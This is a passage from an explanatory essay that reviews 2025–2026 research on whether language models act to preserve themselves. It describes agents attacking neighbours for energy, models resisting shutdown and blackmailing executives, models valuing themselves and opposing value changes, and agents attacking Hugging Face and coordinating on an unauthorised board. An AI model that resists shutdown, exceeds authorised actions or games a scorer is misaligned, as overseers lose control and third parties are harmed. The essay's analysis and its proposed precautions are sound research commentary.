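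When food was plentiful, agents collected it, reproduced and often shared. The researchers tested how agents behaved without food by placing two side by side with 20 units of energy each. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. One agent announced, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

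There was no food to find, so attacking a neighbour could only delay an agent's death. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and taking its neighbour's energy would give it about 20 more.

The researchers then added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its aggression in the original version reflected a genuine survival instinct. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time in both versions, and every rate in the results is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials per version. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials before the change and one of six after it. If the same six of those 12 trials would have ended in an attack under either wording, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 per cent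 of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always headed for the treasure when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed poison that would soon kill the agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead.

The agents that refused may have wanted to live, but they may also have seen that they couldn't deliver the treasure if they died. Those that went ahead advanced about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 when the path was safe, probably because the poison killed them on the way. A better test would let an agent finish the task by dying. If it still refused, it couldn't be refusing in order to complete the task.

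Masumori and Ikegami conclude that human writing is so full of reasoning about survival that LLMs absorb it as part of sensible behaviour. This is plausible, and they invited such reasoning by telling each agent in its instructions that it could "die" and listing its parent and descendants. The claim that larger models are more aggressive fits the evidence less well, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and were among those that walked into the poison.

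### What models say they prefer

Tests of this kind show what a model does in one situation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are consistent across many situations. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which event in a pair they would prefer.

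They then gave each event an average value μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the value fluctuates from one answer to the next. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of values predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are consistent in this sense.

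More capable models fitted the formula better and had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. Random choices would produce a circular preference in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models had one in under 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most in over 60 per cent of cases.

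Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, but also to future changes in their values. Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that present models resist such changes in practice.

The ratios between lives sound more extreme than the choices behind them. The researchers assumed that the value of *N* lives rises with the logarithm of *N*, so that

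value = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Suppose *a* is 0.1 for both countries. Ten American lives are then worth only 0.23 more than one, so a gap of 0.23 in *b* makes one Japanese life equal to ten American ones. With variances of 0.5, a model with that gap would choose a single Japanese life over a single American one about 59 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a mild preference can produce an exchange rate of ten to one.

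In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that the exchange rates also depend on what the model is doing. They asked five models to choose between pairs from a list of 50 events, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed, with saving lives above receiving money and nuclear war near the bottom. But for a typical pair of events, the exchange rate in one context was about two and a half times the rate in another.

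While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions while writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues count self-preservation among the least stable subjects, although three of the five models ranked the events in that category in the same order every time. Part of the variation may come from models guessing what the audience of an essay or video would like to hear, rather than from changes in their own preferences.

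Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency by improving one of the options. A model that prefers curing a painful disease to building a museum should also prefer curing a more painful disease. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements in which one feature gradually became more desirable, and compared every statement with 30 others. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the statement over the same alternative as the statement improved. GPT-5.4 passed 41 per cent of comparisons, or 59 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, with 54 and 74 per cent, so consistency didn't simply grow with capability.

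This test is very strict because a single small dip across the seven statements counts as a failure. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each of the six upward steps right would pass only about 74 per cent of comparisons. GPT-5.4 Mini's preferences may therefore be fairly orderly when it has time to reason. The test also left out Mazeika and colleagues' statements about self-preservation and power.

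The critics have shown that a single figure for how much a model values itself is unreliable, but not that models have no preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) gives some evidence that preferences affect what agents do. It gave models a task that led to a donation and found that how often they tried to complete it depended on who would receive the money. In some versions of the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro was so persistent that the researchers had to stop 106 of its 850 runs after 300 turns. An agent that works harder for a charity it favours is letting a preference that nobody asked for affect its work, though it isn't protecting itself.

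### What agents did in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is harder to blame on researchers forcing models to choose between bad options, a criticism often made of the laboratory tests. Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, and no executive was about to replace the agents.

METR traced the attack mainly to the agents' attempt to understand the test's scorer. Stealing the answers seemed to matter less to them. Neither motive is self-preservation, but the attack was still a problem that had to be dealt with. METR also found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

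A reader of Boudry's blog described the agents' conduct as "functional self-preservation", because they avoided detection and kept themselves running. That may be accurate for some of what they did, but METR's finding suggests that they kept running to learn about the score, and doesn't suggest that they valued running for its own sake. Motives that investigators infer from agents' messages are also uncertain, because the messages may leave out what drove the behaviour.

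The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within what its instructions authorised. An excessive push to complete tasks would explain this behaviour at least as well as a wish to survive. OpenAI also found the fault before release and acted on it, as Drexler and Boudry hope developers will.

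### Five explanations

People have offered at least five explanations for such behaviour. Each makes different predictions about what should happen when researchers change the model's goal, the wording of its instructions or the threat it faces:

| Explanation | Change the goal | Change the wording | Change the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human stories | Matters if it changes the plot | A less dramatic scene reduces resistance | A more dramatic threat increases it |
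| Instrumental reasoning | Resistance stops once the goal is reached | Matters if it changes the goal or its priority | Matters only if it endangers the goal |
| Pursuit of a score | Behaviour follows whatever seems to earn the score | Matters if it changes what seems to earn the score | No threat is needed |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops when goal and order no longer conflict | A clear order ends resistance | Makes no difference once the order is clear |
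| A drive for survival | Resistance continues without a goal | A clear order may not end resistance | Permanent deletion matters more than a pause |

Unclear instructions explain DeepMind's results very well, but they can't explain why models blackmailed people after Anthropic had told them not to. They also don't explain why a model unsure of its instructions would work around the shutdown instead of accepting it. One possible reason, which Chin reports from Palisade's researchers, is that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may teach models to get around obstacles because it mainly rewards the right final answer.

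That suggestion combines instrumental reasoning with the pursuit of a score, and the two are hard to separate. A model might continue with its mathematics to do what the user asked, or because training has made finishing a habit. Researchers could tell it that nobody will grade the answers, but a habit might persist anyway. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest case of pursuing a score, since the agents apparently tried to find out how they would be marked. They may still have reasoned instrumentally about how to do so.

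The best evidence that AI systems resist oversight and shutdown through instrumental reasoning, as a means to their goals, comes from o1 and Gemini. o1 interfered with its monitoring less often when its goal was weaker, and Gemini accepted shutdown once its task was complete. Some models resorted to blackmail without an explicit goal, which is evidence against this explanation unless they had formed a goal of their own, such as continuing to help the company. Some of their reasoning suggests they had formed such a goal.

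Imitation explains the blackmail test well, since stories about well-behaved AI helped to correct the behaviour. It may also explain why models sometimes protect one another. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California on this "peer preservation". The researchers suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect loved ones and even strangers, and they also mention a general reluctance to harm other agents. A selfish drive is a poor explanation, because a model that protects another model isn't directly securing its own survival.

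A model could also be imitating human stories whether it resists shutdown or accepts it, because those stories include both passengers who push children out of the lifeboats and captains who go down with the ship. Neither response alone shows that imitation is the cause. To test the explanation, researchers have to predict which kind of character a model will imitate, or change the stories in its training, as Tice and colleagues did.

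A drive for survival has the least support of the five, but the evidence doesn't rule out a weak one. Palisade found that models resisted more when told they would never run again, as we would expect if they had such a drive. The extra resistance could also come from imitation, because permanent shutdown is more dramatic than a pause. DeepMind's models accepted deletion under clear instructions, so if they had a survival drive, those instructions overrode it.

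It would help to vary these things together. Researchers could finish the model's task, tell it that nobody will score anything more, describe the situation in dull language, and let it choose, without orders, between staying on and switching off. Only a drive for survival would lead them to expect in advance that the model would go to some trouble to stay on. But the model has to believe what they tell it. In Anthropic's version with the identical replacement, some models didn't, and a model that suspects a trick may behave differently.

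Several explanations may also be true at once, and their relative importance may vary between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away its energy in the same situation where GPT-4o attacked, so there may be no general account of LLMs' motives.

### Does it matter if the deception is only apparent?

Boudry would call this "merely the appearance of deception", because fooling people doesn't help a released LLM spread. He compares it to a chatbot's declaration of undying love.

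Boudry's standard for real deception is too high. A swindler with no children or relatives gains nothing in evolutionary terms by cheating a neighbour, but he still deceives him. Boudry could answer that the swindler's abilities evolved because lying helped his ancestors. But an LLM's habits also developed through training, which may have rewarded it for fooling raters.

The executive in Anthropic's test would have received the same threat whether the model was acting to preserve itself, acting to finish its work or continuing the scenario as a thriller would.

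The distinction matters because a model playing a role should stop when the scenario changes and has no reason to prepare for a future conflict, while a model with a lasting aim might behave well through every test and wait for a better opportunity. A sentence or two of instruction greatly changed most of the behaviour in these experiments, which looks more like role-playing. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a shared task, not a lasting aim, to do serious harm together over the few days of the attack.

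The right remedy also depends partly on why models behave this way. Better stories should help if models are imitating bad ones, and clearer instructions should help if the original ones were confusing. Chin recommends some precautions that don't require knowing the motive, such as limiting the tools an agent can use unsupervised. Another is an off switch that works without the agent's cooperation, though someone still has to notice in time that the agent needs switching off.
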